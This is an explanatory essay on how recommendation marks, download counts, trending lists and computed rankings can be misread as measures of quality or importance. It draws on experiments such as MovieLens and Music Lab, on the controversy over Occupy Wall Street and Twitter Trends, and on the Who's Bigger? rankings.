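An older version of Netflix's help page on ratings explained that the percentage showed how close a match the company expected a title to be for that profile. The current version, *How to rate TV shows and movies*, no longer includes the percentage and instead describes two marks. A double thumbs-up icon means that Netflix thinks a title is a good match for the viewer, and a "Most Liked" label goes to the titles with the most positive ratings from members. Viewers can rate a title "Not for me", "I like this" or "Love this!", and some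 older devices may still show stars.

Netflix now has separate marks for its personal prediction and the public's opinion, which people could confuse under the old star ratings. But the double thumbs-up is an odd icon for the prediction, because viewers also use it to say that they love something. A newcomer could easily think it means that other people loved the title, which would repeat the confusion over the stars. This is only a possibility until somebody asks viewers what they think the icon means.

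It is also not entirely clear what the recommendation system predicts. Netflix's general description of the system says that it estimates how likely a person is to enjoy a title. Further down the same page, Netflix says that it uses feedback to improve its prediction of what the person is "most likely to watch". The Ukraine documentary and the Adam Sandler film show how much the two can differ.

In November 2026 Netflix began testing AI Discover, a new tab in its TV app, with a limited group of American subscribers. Viewers pick a theme such as "Scare Me" or "Family Movie Night" and then see matching titles (Moss, 2026, *Netflix launches new AI discover option to find what to watch*). A theme makes the purpose of a recommendation much clearer than star ratings did, since few people would think a film was good just because it was listed under "Scare Me".

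### When a displayed prediction changes the rating

A displayed prediction can contaminate ratings even when people know exactly what it is. Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, showed this with MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad* describes their three experiments:

- Users rated films again that they had rated before, while the site showed some "predictions" that differed from their earlier ratings.
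- Users rated films for the first time. Some saw predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered, while a control group saw only the real ones.
- Users rated films again on three different scales and said what they thought of each scale.

In the first experiment, people tended to move their ratings towards the false prediction, and some switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse. In the second, they tended to rate towards whatever prediction they saw, accurate or not. Ratings are somewhat unstable even without interference. According to *Explanations and Interface Variations*, a set of lecture slides by Sami (2009), people who re-rated a film gave it the same rating about 60% of the time, and more often when the site showed them an accurate prediction. So some of the apparent consistency in people's ratings came from the display.

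In the third experiment, users preferred finer scales to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a like-or-dislike scale made ratings more positive. But predictions were only slightly more accurate with more stars, which gives some support to Netflix's later decision to do without them.

In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) found that predictions moved people's ratings in three controlled laboratory experiments, two of them with television programmes. They asked for people's opinions at the time of viewing, which makes it less likely that participants were using the prediction to fill in what they had forgotten, as someone rating a film from memory might reasonably do. They describe the effect as "continuous and linear", meaning that ratings shifted in proportion to how far the researchers had altered the prediction.

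They explain it as anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. Anchoring doesn't require any belief about what the number measures, so these experiments don't show scope misattribution. The experiments also don't establish whether people enjoyed a programme more or only reported that they had.

A linear effect has an awkward consequence for any company that checks its predictions against ratings. If k is the fraction of the gap that people close, then

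rating given = rating without a prediction + k × (displayed prediction − rating without a prediction)

Suppose seeing a prediction moves viewers' ratings a fraction k of the way toward it, and k is 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration. Viewers who would have given a film 3 stars see a prediction of 4 and give it 3.3 on average. The prediction was wrong by a full star, but the company measures an error of only 0.7. In general, the measured error is (1 − k) times the real one, so showing predictions makes the system look more accurate than it is.

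The distorted ratings then become data for later predictions. If the company replaced its prediction of 4 with the new average of 3.3, the next viewers would give about 3.09, so the error would shrink gradually over several rounds. Keeping the old ratings in the data would slow the correction further. The Minnesota researchers likewise concluded that a recommender would take longer than expected to recover from false ratings. But they also found that users noticed poor predictions and became dissatisfied with the system, which limits the manipulation.

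Changing how a predicted rating is displayed does not seem to be enough to stop it from biasing people's own ratings. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), Adomavicius and colleagues compared seven display designs, and none removed the bias. The Minnesota team advised letting people rate a film without seeing the prediction.

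## Download counts in the Music Lab experiment, taken as a sign of merit

A download count is the exact number of times people have downloaded a song and involves no prediction, but someone choosing music may take it as a sign that the song is good. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how such counts affect people's choices. They built a music website, Music Lab, and let only some visitors see the counts. Showing the counts made popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed.

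### Eight versions of one market

The songs had to be unknown so that visitors would not already have opinions about them. The researchers took a random sample of about 200 bands from the paying members of a site where musicians posted their work. They removed 51 that toured widely or already had a large following, and contacted 133 of the rest. Fifty-one agreed, and the researchers used one song from each of 48 of them, the most that would fit legibly on a screen. A college radio DJ and a website's music editor recognised none of the bands or songs.

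The two original experiments had 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through Bolt, a website popular with American teenagers and young adults. Participants chose songs from a menu, rated each one from one to five stars after listening, and could then download it. The site randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent group that saw only the names of the songs and bands. Everyone else also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

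Participants who saw download counts each belonged to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people. Every world started with the same 48 songs and no downloads, and its counts included only its own members' downloads. The researchers could therefore check whether a hit in one world was also a hit in the others, which is impossible in a real market because nobody can rerun its history.

In the first experiment the menu was a grid, and the site shuffled the songs for each participant. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give these figures for the people who saw counts:

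| | First experiment (shuffled grid) | Second experiment (sorted column) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality of downloads in the eight worlds (Gini coefficient) | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The first experiment showed the songs in a randomly ordered grid, so position cannot explain the preference for popular songs. The counts must have drawn people. In the second experiment, the leading song had both the highest count and the best position, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

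The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the songs shared the downloads:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| ÷ 2S

Here m is a song's share of all downloads and S is the number of songs. The result is 0 when every song has the same share and close to 1 when one song gets all the downloads. It was only 0.19 for the independent group in the second experiment. Salganik and Watts compare the difference between the two experiments to the difference in income inequality between countries like France and countries like Peru.

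To measure unpredictability, the researchers took the difference in a song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds, averaged those differences, and averaged the results across all songs. If a song got 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in another and 8% in a third, the differences would be 3, 3 and 6 percentage points, and its unpredictability would be 4 points. Chance alone makes any two groups differ somewhat, so the researchers made the same comparison between random halves of the independent group. In both experiments, the worlds differed more than these halves did. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, though this increase narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

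Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. Better songs did better on average across the eight worlds. A real market, however, is like a single world, so its participants can't see how a song would do on average.

Salganik and Watts later called the measure "appeal", a more accurate name because the measure depends on who is listening. Their third experiment had 2,930 participants, who were older and more international than the earlier ones. The correlation between the songs' appeal to this group and to the previous one was only 0.37. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the second experiment's eight worlds but came fifth and sixth in the third experiment's two. So even a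 download count that chance has not distorted may reflect the tastes of people quite unlike the person reading it.

The older participants also listened to about twice as many songs each, and a song's success seems to have been more predictable among them. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept appealing songs from going unnoticed.

### What happened when the counts were false

All the counts in these experiments were true. A 2008 follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the songs' apparent popularity, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity. The inversion also weakened the relationship between appeal and popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

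Downloads may have fallen because people spent their few listens on songs they did not like. In the original experiments, the median participant listened to one song and downloaded none. Someone who hears one poor song and leaves cannot discover that the download count was wrong, and can warn the next visitor only by not adding to it.

Inverting the download counts gave good evidence that counts change behaviour, because the songs that gained from it had previously been unpopular. It is less useful as evidence of scope misattribution, because the counts shown to participants were false. Even someone who understood exactly what a download count measures would have been misled about how many people had downloaded each song.

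### A model with two songs

Whether a better song recovers depends partly on how strongly people respond to its rival's lead. Suppose song A would get 60% of downloads if nobody saw any counts, and song B would get 40%. Call song A's current share x. The next person to download a song has a 70% chance of following the counts and a 30% chance of judging independently, so the chance that they download song A is

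0.7 × x² ÷ (x² + (1 − x)²) + 0.3 × 0.6

Squaring the shares exaggerates a lead. A song with 75% of past downloads gets 90% of the people who follow the counts, much as the top song in a sorted column might attract more than its share of listeners. If song A has fallen to 25%, its chance of the next download is

0.7 × 0.0625 ÷ 0.625 + 0.18 = 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25

This chance equals its current share, so the share tends to stay where it is. The middle column of the table gives the chance at other shares.

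| Song A's current share | Chance of next download, squared shares | Chance of next download, plain shares |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.1% | 32.0% |
| 25% | 25.0% | 35.5% |
| 30% | 28.9% | 39.0% |
| 40% | 39.5% | 46.0% |
| 50% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| 60% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| 90% | 87.1% | 81.0% |

The better song's share is stable at 25%. If it slips to 20%, the chance that the next download is of that song is above 20%, which tends to pull the share back up. If it rises to 30%, the chance is below 30%, which tends to pull it back down. The better song can therefore stay behind indefinitely, even though three in ten people ignore the counts.

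The model has another stable share at about 86%, and the tipping point between the two is about 42%. If the songs start level, song A will more often end in front, but bad luck in the first few downloads can push its share below the tipping point. When song A wins, the counts put the songs in the right order but greatly exaggerate the difference between them, since song A deserved only a 60% share.

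Now suppose that people who follow the counts choose each song in proportion to its share, as if each of them copied one earlier download picked at random. Plain x replaces the squared term, and song A's chance of the next download becomes

0.7x + 0.18

The chance that the next download is song A equals song A's current share, x, only when x is 0.6. Below that, the chance is higher than the share, and above it, the chance is lower, so song A's share drifts to 60% wherever it starts. Just as many people follow the counts as before, but they no longer exaggerate song A's lead.

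The recovery is slow because each new download is a smaller part of the total. Halving the gap to 60% takes about ten times as many downloads. If song A had a 25% share after 100 downloads, its expected share would be about 42% after 1,000 and 51% after 10,000. Someone who checked the counts after 1,000 downloads would still see the better song in second place. Delays like this could affect which works people eventually remember.

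*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes a similar recovery. If enough people choose what is best instead of following the crowd, their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option may take the lead even if only a small minority chose it at first. The recovery of the best songs after the inversion fits this description, but it doesn't show which rule people were following.

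### When popularity tracks quality

*Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* extends the analysis to a whole catalogue. In its model, a site shows each user a few items and the user picks the best of them, which adds one to that item's count. More popular items are more likely to appear. The chance of showing an item is proportional to

1 ÷ rank^α

where α sets how strongly the site favours popular items. If α is 0, every item has the same chance of appearing. Users then need to compare only two items each for the popularity ranking to match the quality ranking in the long run.

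A mild preference for popular items can undo this. Suppose each user sees two films, and the second-best film has become the most popular. It often appears beside weaker films and wins. The best film would beat it in a direct comparison, but the two seldom appear together, so the second-best film can remain the most popular. For a video service with 100 titles and an α of about 0.5, each user would have to compare at least nine titles to guarantee that the best one ended up the most popular.

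A strong preference for popular items can be less harmful, because the site then shows the two leading films together more often and users can choose the better one. Errors also occur mostly near the top of the ranking. With ten items, two shown to each user and an α of 1, the market can settle into any of four rankings, one correct and three that differ from it only in the order of the best two or three items. In such a market, popularity would be a good way to avoid the worst items but a poor way to identify the best.

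The model also includes users who simply take the most popular item. If all the other users see a random selection of K items from a catalogue of N, the best item is certain to end up on top only if the share of these users is below

K(K − 1) ÷ (N(N − 1) + K(K − 1))

For a catalogue the size of Music Lab's, with 48 songs and four shown to each person, the second-best song could keep a lead it had gained by luck if about 0.5% of users (12 ÷ 2,268) took the top song. When the site also favours popular items and at least half of its users take the top one, no amount of careful comparison by the others can guarantee the right order.

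*How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* uses a different model and test. Its 1,000 items have quality scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some choices depend on popularity rank, and the rest depend on quality, with an item's chance of being chosen proportional to its quality. The test is the average quality of the chosen items, which is about 0.67 when every choice depends on quality and 0.5 when every choice depends on popularity.

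Relying on popularity for some choices raised average quality only in a narrow range, where people favoured the top items but still looked some way down the list (an α of about 1). The best result came when about 30% of choices depended on popularity. If people explored widely, popularity added only noise. If they looked at little beyond the top few items, early luck determined the ranking before quality could influence it.

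The two models' findings on whether a little popularity bias is harmful are compatible, because one measures whether the best item reaches the top and the other measures how good the average choice is. A ranking can get its first two places wrong and still direct most people to good items. Both models give every item a fixed quality score, although the first has an extension for groups of users with different tastes.

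Cañamares and Castells (2018), in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, examine how people discover items in the first place. An item's popularity, measured as the number of people known to like it, depends on how many people have come across it as well as on how many would like it. With invented figures, and assuming that people discover songs regardless of whether they will like them:

| | Share who have heard it | Share of listeners who like it | Known likes per 1,000 people |
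|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily promoted song | 40% | 30% | 120 |
| Obscure song | 5% | 80% | 40 |

The promoted song has three times as many likes, but a new listener is much more likely to enjoy the obscure one. The average rating ranks them correctly because it divides each song's likes by its number of listeners. If people's chances of discovering and rating an item depend only on whether they like it, popularity and average rating both produce the best possible single ranking for everyone.

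Cañamares and Castells checked this with about 1,000 music tracks and 1,000 people. They assigned each person about 100 random tracks and asked whether the person liked each one and had heard it before. They then ranked the tracks by popularity and by average rating, using only the opinions of people who already knew them, which is the kind of data a real service has. When they tested these rankings against people's opinions of all their assigned tracks, popularity did slightly worse than choosing at random, and average rating did somewhat better than popularity. Popularity had looked good on the usual test, which counts only tracks that people already know. A music service that relied on that test could wrongly conclude that recommending its most popular tracks served listeners well.

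A site's owners can also change the ranking rule. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* reports that, in simulations based on Music Lab, visible counts increased expected downloads when the site ordered songs by a combination of appeal, estimated quality, current downloads and the visibility of each position. On this view, social influence is harmful mainly when a site uses it badly. But the measure of success is again downloads, and a ranking that maximises downloads does not necessarily favour the songs with the most merit.

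### Do people infer merit?

Music Lab did not record what participants thought a high download count meant. Salganik and Watts suggest that people might follow a high count because they treat popularity as a sign of quality when there are too many products to examine, or because they want to hear what others are hearing so that they have something in common to talk about. The researchers acknowledge that the two reasons are difficult to tell apart. The wish for something to talk about was probably weak in Music Lab, since the bands were unknown and participants could not share opinions on the site.

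Listeners may instead have used the download counts to save effort. Apart from the names, the counts were the only information available to someone choosing one song out of 48. A person can start with the most downloaded song without any firm belief about its merit. Doing so may also be sensible, in the way *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* describes choosing a busy restaurant in an unfamiliar city.

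In the second experiment, 40.1% of listens led to a download among people who saw download counts, compared with 37.7% in the independent group. People who saw counts also gave slightly higher ratings, averaging 3.31 stars compared with 3.22. Both differences are small compared with the effect of the counts on which songs people tried. The counts may have influenced people's opinions even less than these differences suggest, because people who saw them mostly heard popular songs, which tended to be more appealing anyway. In the third experiment, the gap in downloads was wider, at 19.3% compared with 14.3%.

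Most participants therefore seem to have used the counts to choose which songs to hear, then judged those songs largely for themselves. This resembles the finding of Williams-Ceci and colleagues that rank affected people's clicks but not their trust. Most of the harm was to songs that people never tried. Someone who skips a song because of its low count has, in practice, treated the count as settling whether the song is worth hearing, whatever they would say in a survey.

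Survey answers can also be unreliable. When Salganik and colleagues asked participants about several bands, more than 15% claimed at least some familiarity with Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had made up.

The songs in Music Lab were unknown, so familiarity could not have guided choices there, but it matters on ordinary services. In *Item Familiarity Effects in User-Centric Evaluations of Recommender Systems*, Jannach, Lerche and Jugovac (2015) asked people recruited online to assess recommendations from several methods. Participants rated a list of popular items, the same for everyone, as the best match for their own preferences. They were also more likely to accept items they already knew. This reverses the confusion over Netflix's stars, where people took a personal prediction for public opinion. The popular items may have suited many participants, but participants may also have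 rated familiar items more favourably because they found them easier to judge.

Researchers disagree about whether users notice when a recommender favours popular items. In *Computational Versus Perceived Popularity Miscalibration in Recommender Systems*, Lesota and colleagues (2023) found that people did perceive differences between music recommendation algorithms, and presented this as a challenge to earlier studies. The team treated popularity bias as a mismatch between how popular the recommended music was and how popular the person's usual music was. This may explain some of the disagreement, since listeners know their own habits much better than they know a track's overall popularity.

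## Twitter's trending list, taken as a measure of importance

Twitter's Trends list showed topics whose mentions had just risen sharply, not those with the most people discussing them, so a small topic could displace a much larger one. In autumn 2011, supporters of Occupy Wall Street, a protest movement against economic inequality, noticed that their main hashtag was missing from the list in New York, where the protests had begun. Some of them accused Twitter of censorship.

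Twitter, now X, introduced Trends in 2008. By 2011 the list showed ten terms taken from about 250 million tweets a day, and users could choose a worldwide version or one for a particular country or city.

### The missing hashtag

The Occupy Wall Street protests began on 17 September. A month later, Nieman Lab's *Why hasn't #OccupyWallStreet trended in New York?* (2011) reported that the hashtag had trended in Vancouver, Portland and San Francisco, but not in New York. #OccupyBoston had trended in many American cities but never in Boston. According to an analysis quoted in The Rumpus' *#OccupyWallStreet not trending in New York* (2011), the only related terms to trend in Boston were "Dewey Sq" and "Dewey Square", the site of the camp.

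In *Protesters cry censorship*, Copeland quotes an Occupy supporter who asked why a crude joke was on the list when #ows and #occupy were not. The journalist Susie Cagle found that new tweets with the Occupy Oakland hashtag arrived too quickly to read. In KPBS's *How Twitter's Trending Algorithm Picks Its Topics* (2011), she says she was surprised not to see the protests trending after a month.

Twitter denied blocking any Occupy terms. Its spokesman Matt Graves told the same programme that the list reflected what people were talking about more "than they were a minute ago, an hour ago or a day ago", and the protests had been going on for weeks. The company had given a similar explanation in December 2010, when users asked why #wikileaks was missing from the list after the WikiLeaks website began releasing American diplomatic cables. Twitter said in a statement then that it "favors novelty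 over popularity", according to MediaPost, and that discussion of WikiLeaks was not growing quickly enough compared with an average day.

Gilad Lotan of SocialFlow, a social media company, looked at how often people used the various Occupy terms and when and where each had trended. He concluded that the movement's steady growth had hurt its chances of trending. It was also competing with the death of Steve Jobs and Kim Kardashian's wedding.

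### Growth instead of volume

Twitter had good reason not to rank terms by volume. In *Can an algorithm be wrong?* (Social Media Collective, 2011), the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie notes that a plain count might produce a list of pronouns and articles. In *#WikiLeaks & Twitter Trending Topics*, the OpenNet Initiative similarly asks why "lol" had not trended if heavy traffic was enough.

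Josh Elman, who worked on Trends at Twitter, described the basic method in comments on the blog Student Activism (2010). Twitter modelled how often people normally used each term, compared this with the most recent period, and listed the terms that were furthest above their usual level. A simple burst score does something similar:

burst score = (observed posts − expected posts) ÷ √(expected posts)

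This is not Twitter's formula, which the company has never published. The square root estimates how much an hourly count varies by chance if people post independently of one another. A count that averages 10,000 will typically vary by about 100, and one that averages 100 by about 10. The score is the rise divided by this typical variation.

| | Expected posts per hour | Observed posts per hour | Burst score |
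|---|---|---|---|
| Large protest movement | 10,000 | 10,500 | 500 ÷ 100 = 5 |
| New joke | 100 | 1,000 | 900 ÷ 10 = 90 |

The movement has more than ten times as many posts as the joke, but the joke scores 18 times as high. To match the joke's score, the movement would need 9,000 extra posts in an hour.

Steady growth does little to raise a topic's score. Suppose a movement starts at 1,000 posts an hour and grows by 5% a day, and the expected number of posts is the previous day's number. After about seven weeks the movement is ten times as large, but its score has risen only from 1.6 to 5. A topic that jumps from 100 posts an hour to 10,000 and stays there scores 990 at first, then falls to zero once the expected number catches up.

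Whether a term trends depends heavily on how its expected number is calculated. Angus Johnston, who ran Student Activism, was baffled that "Sundays" had trended in December 2010 while "Wikileaks", with far more tweets, had not. People tweet about Sundays every weekend, so the word was hardly new. Elman replied that they seldom use it on other days, so on Sundays it rises far above its average. As a hypothetical example, a term that gets 400 posts an hour every Sunday and 50 an hour on other days averages 100 an hour over the week. On Sunday it scores 30 against that average but 0 against previous Sundays. Both calculations reward sudden growth, but "Sundays" makes the list only when it is compared with its weekly average.

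Twitter also considered who was posting. A revised version of Gillespie's essay, *Can an Algorithm be Wrong?* (2012), lists several criteria that the company had disclosed. Twitter favoured terms that spread across separate clusters of users and appeared in original tweets, not just retweets, and it set a higher threshold for terms that had trended before.

These criteria may explain why the phrase "Occupy Boston" trended worldwide in October 2011 while #OccupyBoston, with three times the traffic, did not. Johnston's educated guess in Student Activism (2011) was that committed supporters were repeating the hashtag, while journalists, local people and curious onlookers used the ordinary phrase.

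People tweeting about the movement also divided their tweets among over 100,000 Occupy hashtags, which together were used up to 330,000 times a day, according to Twitter figures reported in The Next Web's *Over 100K different hashtags used to discuss Occupy Wall Street on Twitter* (2011). Even on the busiest day, tweets with an Occupy hashtag made up at most about 0.13% of the 250 million sent. People who followed mainly other supporters could easily have overestimated how widely Twitter users were discussing the protests.

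### Whether Twitter rigged the list

Some data did seem to conflict with Twitter's explanation. The Conversation's *Did Twitter censor Occupy Wall Street?* used figures from Trendistic, an independent tracking site, to examine 1 October, when police arrested 700 protesters on the Brooklyn Bridge. #october trended for most of that day, although it had been in use longer and at a higher level than #occupywallstreet. #occupywallstreet also rose more steeply than #whatyoushouldknowaboutme, which trended for nearly the whole day.

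The article says that this was not a conspiracy and that its analysis was incomplete. Trendistic could count public tweets, but outsiders did not know how Twitter defined a cluster of users. A steep rise in tweets among people who all followed one another might have looked impressive on a chart but failed Twitter's test for trending.

The movement's main hashtag trended in San Francisco, which also counts against deliberate suppression, since a company trying to hide the movement would have had little reason to allow that. When police cleared the New York camp in November, "The NYPD", "Foley Square" and a misspelling of Zuccotti Park all trended, although #occupywallstreet still did not. Nieman Lab's *In which Occupy Wall Street (though not #occupywallstreet) finally trends on Twitter* (2011) presents this as further evidence that the algorithm rewarded spikes. This evidence does not rule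 out a block on the main hashtag alone, but such a block would have achieved very little while other terms related to the protest were trending.

Twitter acknowledged excluding profanity from the list and selling places on it to advertisers. Outsiders also manipulated it. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that one type of fake campaign produced at least 20% of the top ten global trends and up to half of those in Turkey. These campaigns used thousands of hijacked accounts to post a phrase simultaneously, then deleted the tweets within seconds. This works on a list that rewards bursts because a little-used phrase needs few posts to stand out. Complaints about rigging were therefore sometimes justified, but there is no good evidence that Twitter suppressed Occupy Wall Street.

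### What the complaints assumed

A list can follow its own rule and still mislead people who take it for a ranking of public importance. Gillespie argues that accusations of censorship reveal this misreading. People who see censorship as the only explanation for a missing term assume that the list would otherwise measure public discussion accurately. He gives six other explanations, including that the topic could have been less popular than its supporters thought, that it could have been popular but discussed at a steady rate, and that celebrity news could have crowded it out. In the 2011 version, he writes that people equate "the 'trends' list with what matters".

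Gillespie inferred this from the complaints, but people could have complained for several reasons. Someone annoyed that a joke outranked a protest might have believed the protest had more tweets, believed it mattered more, or just wanted publicity for it. He accepts that some people repeated the charge casually or out of frustration, and that some users understood the list better than others.

The comments under Johnston's 2010 post are more explicit. One reader complained that Trends no longer gave "a true reflection of what people are discussing", which treats it as a measure of popularity. Johnston knew that the list did not simply count tweets, but still found it bizarre that "the biggest global news story of the year" could fail to trend. Elman, a Twitter employee, replied that he personally considered WikiLeaks very important, but that this did not make it widespread among Twitter's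 users. Johnston expected importance to put a topic on the list, and Elman explained that it would not. We can't tell from this exchange how many other users shared Johnston's expectation.

Twitter's own wording encouraged it. In 2016, Twitter told users that Trends helped them discover the emerging topics "that matter most to you".

Gillespie also makes a political argument that does not depend on anyone misreading the list. Twitter favored new topics, which gave passing jokes an advantage over persistent problems, and topics that crossed between clusters, which gave less weight to what a small community discussed intensely. It could have done the opposite, and Occupy Wall Street would then have ranked higher. Even if users understood what the list measured, they could still question whether Twitter should have shown it to millions of people. Nieman Lab points out that the same criticism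 applies to news editors, who also tend to value newness over almost everything else.

### Experiments on perceived importance

There is little experimental evidence on whether a trending list changes what people consider important. The most direct test is Zhang and Ng's *#TrendingNow* (2023). In March 2022, they showed students at an American university summaries of seven topics that had recently trended in either the United States or Singapore. Some students also saw each topic's rank and number of tweets, while a control group did not. Zhang and Ng shuffled the order of the topics, so position could not explain the results.

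Students then ranked the topics by importance to themselves, to Twitter users and to the general public. Those who saw the ranks and counts gave rankings closer to Twitter's. The effect on what they thought mattered to others carried over to what mattered to them, in both countries. The method section gives a final sample of 331 students, 150 of whom saw the ranks, although the abstract gives 319.

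Using tweet counts to judge what matters to Twitter users is reasonable. The students' rankings for the general public and for themselves are better evidence of scope misattribution, since nothing on the screen measured either. But the students had just seen a ranked list before the researchers asked them to produce one, and some may have copied it because they had no other view, especially about Singapore. All the topics had trended, so the experiment tested the effect of ranks and counts, not of the word "trending". It also doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

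*Agenda Cueing Effects of News and Social Media* (2018) tested whether people consider an issue important because they believe others are giving it attention, even if they have seen none of the coverage. In two experiments, cues about news coverage had significant effects on five of six issues, and cues about attention from Twitter users had significant effects on four of six. On gun control, both kinds of cue had effects as large as some of the strongest in earlier research on news. A trending list is an obvious way for people to learn what others are discussing, though the cues in these experiments were not trending lists.

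No experiment seems to have tested whether a trending label changes how important journalists judge a story to be. Schlessinger and colleagues note that a Google News search for "trending on Twitter" returned hundreds of results from a single week. So news outlets often mention trends, but a journalist may write about one because it makes an easy story.

Schlessinger and colleagues measured how trending affects posting. Real events usually cause both the trend and the tweets, so the researchers studied hashtags that organised campaigns had pushed onto the list, 418 in Turkey and 75 in India. They excluded the campaigns' own tweets and allowed for people who had seen the hashtag from someone they followed. Trending increased new tweets by 60% to 130% within five minutes, or only about one extra tweet a minute. Being on the list therefore caused some of the activity that the list tracks, though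 people may use a hashtag without thinking it important, or to mock it.

### What X's list measures now

X still defines a trend as something "popular now", which leaves out subjects with long-standing or daily popularity. Its help page no longer says that trends matter most to the user. The page does say that the number of posts is only one factor, but X displays an approximate count beside some trends, which could easily lead readers to think that the list ranks topics by number of posts.

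By default, X also tailors the list to each user. X's *Trends Recommendations* explains that the system first gives each topic a score for how "trendy" it is, then another for how similar it is to the user's interests. Similarity gets 50% more weight, so a topic's preliminary score is proportional to

trend score + 1.5 × similarity score

If both scores ran from 0 to 1, a topic with a strong surge (0.9) but little connection to the user's interests (0.2) would get 1.2. A topic with a weaker surge (0.5) but a close connection to those interests (0.8) would get 1.7 and rank higher. Machine learning models, which X trains on users' clicks, then reorder the topics to maximise engagement. The list therefore ranks surging topics roughly by how likely this user is to engage with them.

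A topic can therefore be missing from one person's list and prominent on another's at the same time, so its absence is even weaker evidence about its public importance than it was in 2011. Users can still see an untailored list for a particular place under the Trending tab, and X does not personalise the trends beside the main feed in the European Union.

In December 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that X had brought back a Global Trending section, with categories such as News and Business and a feed headed "Popular today". Social Media Today's *Wanna' know who's still using X, and what they're discussing the most* describes the section as showing which posts are generating discussion at any given moment. The heading suggests that the feed shows the most popular posts over the whole day, which could be quite different from the posts attracting attention right now.

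## Online rankings and chatbot lists, taken as a cultural canon

A cultural canon is the set of works or people that a culture treats as most worth knowing, teaching and preserving. It can last for centuries, while trending topics usually fade within days. Many groups help choose it. Teachers put books on reading lists, critics argue for them, editors pick them for anthologies, juries give them prizes, and publishers keep them in print. *The Goodreads Classics* (Walsh and Antoniak, 2021) cites the view that a title becomes established when "more than one set of arbiters" endorses it over a long period.

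These arbiters had prejudices and often copied one another, but they were at least trying to decide which works deserved attention, and they disagreed. Disagreement gives a neglected work more chances to be noticed. Suppose each of ten anthology editors has a 10% chance of including a certain poem. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one includes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten copy one ranking that has a 10% chance of including the poem, the chance stays at 10%. Real editors copy one another to some extent, so the chance falls between these two figures.

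An online ranking or a chatbot's list could affect a canon in two ways. More people may rely on the same source, and that source reflects something other than worth, such as how often people have viewed a page. There is strong evidence that such lists favour works and people that are already famous. There is only scattered evidence that users take the lists as judgments of worth, and almost none that canons have changed as a result.

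### "Who's Bigger?" and historical significance

In *Who's Bigger?* (2013), the computer scientist Steven Skiena and the Google engineer Charles Ward tried to compute who matters most in history. They ranked the more than 840,000 people with articles in the English-language Wikipedia by what they call "significance". The top ten were Jesus, Napoleon, Muhammad, Shakespeare, Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Adolf Hitler, Aristotle, Alexander the Great and Thomas Jefferson.

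Skiena and Ward (2012) had explained the method in a set of slides with the same title. They started with six measurements for each person. Two were versions of PageRank, the link-based score that Google's founders devised. One version counted links from every Wikipedia page, and the other counted only links from pages about people. The other four were the views, edits and length of the person's Wikipedia article, and how often the person appeared in the news.

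They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that explain why measurements rise and fall together. Their example is fitting a man for a suit, where most of the measurements depend on how wide and how tall he is. They found two factors in the Wikipedia data, which they named "celebrity" and "gravitas". The table shows how closely each measurement is tied to each factor, with 1 as the maximum.

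| Measurement | Celebrity | Gravitas |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank, all pages | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| PageRank, people only | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Page views | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Edits | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Article length | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Mentions in the news | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Skiena and Ward added the two factors together to measure present fame, which put Britney Spears 20th and Aristotle 24th. To compare people from different periods, they counted names in millions of scanned books and estimated how reputations fade. They used this estimate to project recent figures' fame 170 years ahead. They also lowered the celebrity scores of contemporary people, because Wikipedia covers them in unusual detail.

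A person's achievements affect the ranking only through the attention they attract, mostly from Wikipedia's editors and readers. Attention can also have other causes. The botanist Carl Linnaeus came third on the first version of PageRank because the article on every species he named links to his, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis explains in SIAM News (2013).

Skiena sometimes described the ranking in equally narrow terms. In Pacific Standard's *Jesus Christ*, he says that it measures "meme strength", or how successfully the idea of a person spreads through time, from an Anglo-American perspective. But he also says that it reflects the people "who Americans know or should know". Whom Americans should know is a much broader question than whom they do know, which is close to what the data can show. Davis found the same range of claims in the book, which also describes highly ranked figures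 as those "most worth knowing", so here the people who built the ranking drew the wider conclusion themselves.

They also proposed using the ranking to decide who belongs in history textbooks. Skiena had failed to recognise many of the names in his daughter's textbook and checked them against the ranking. According to a review for The Times by the historian Gerard DeGroot, *Wikipedia* (2014), the book's rule is that textbooks should probably leave out anyone ranked below 5,000. That would exclude Lech Walesa and Julius Nyerere, the first presidents of post-communist Poland and independent Tanzania. Davis thought that most of Skiena's suggested changes were sensible but that nobody needed a ranking to think of them.

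### The critics' objections and the authors' defence

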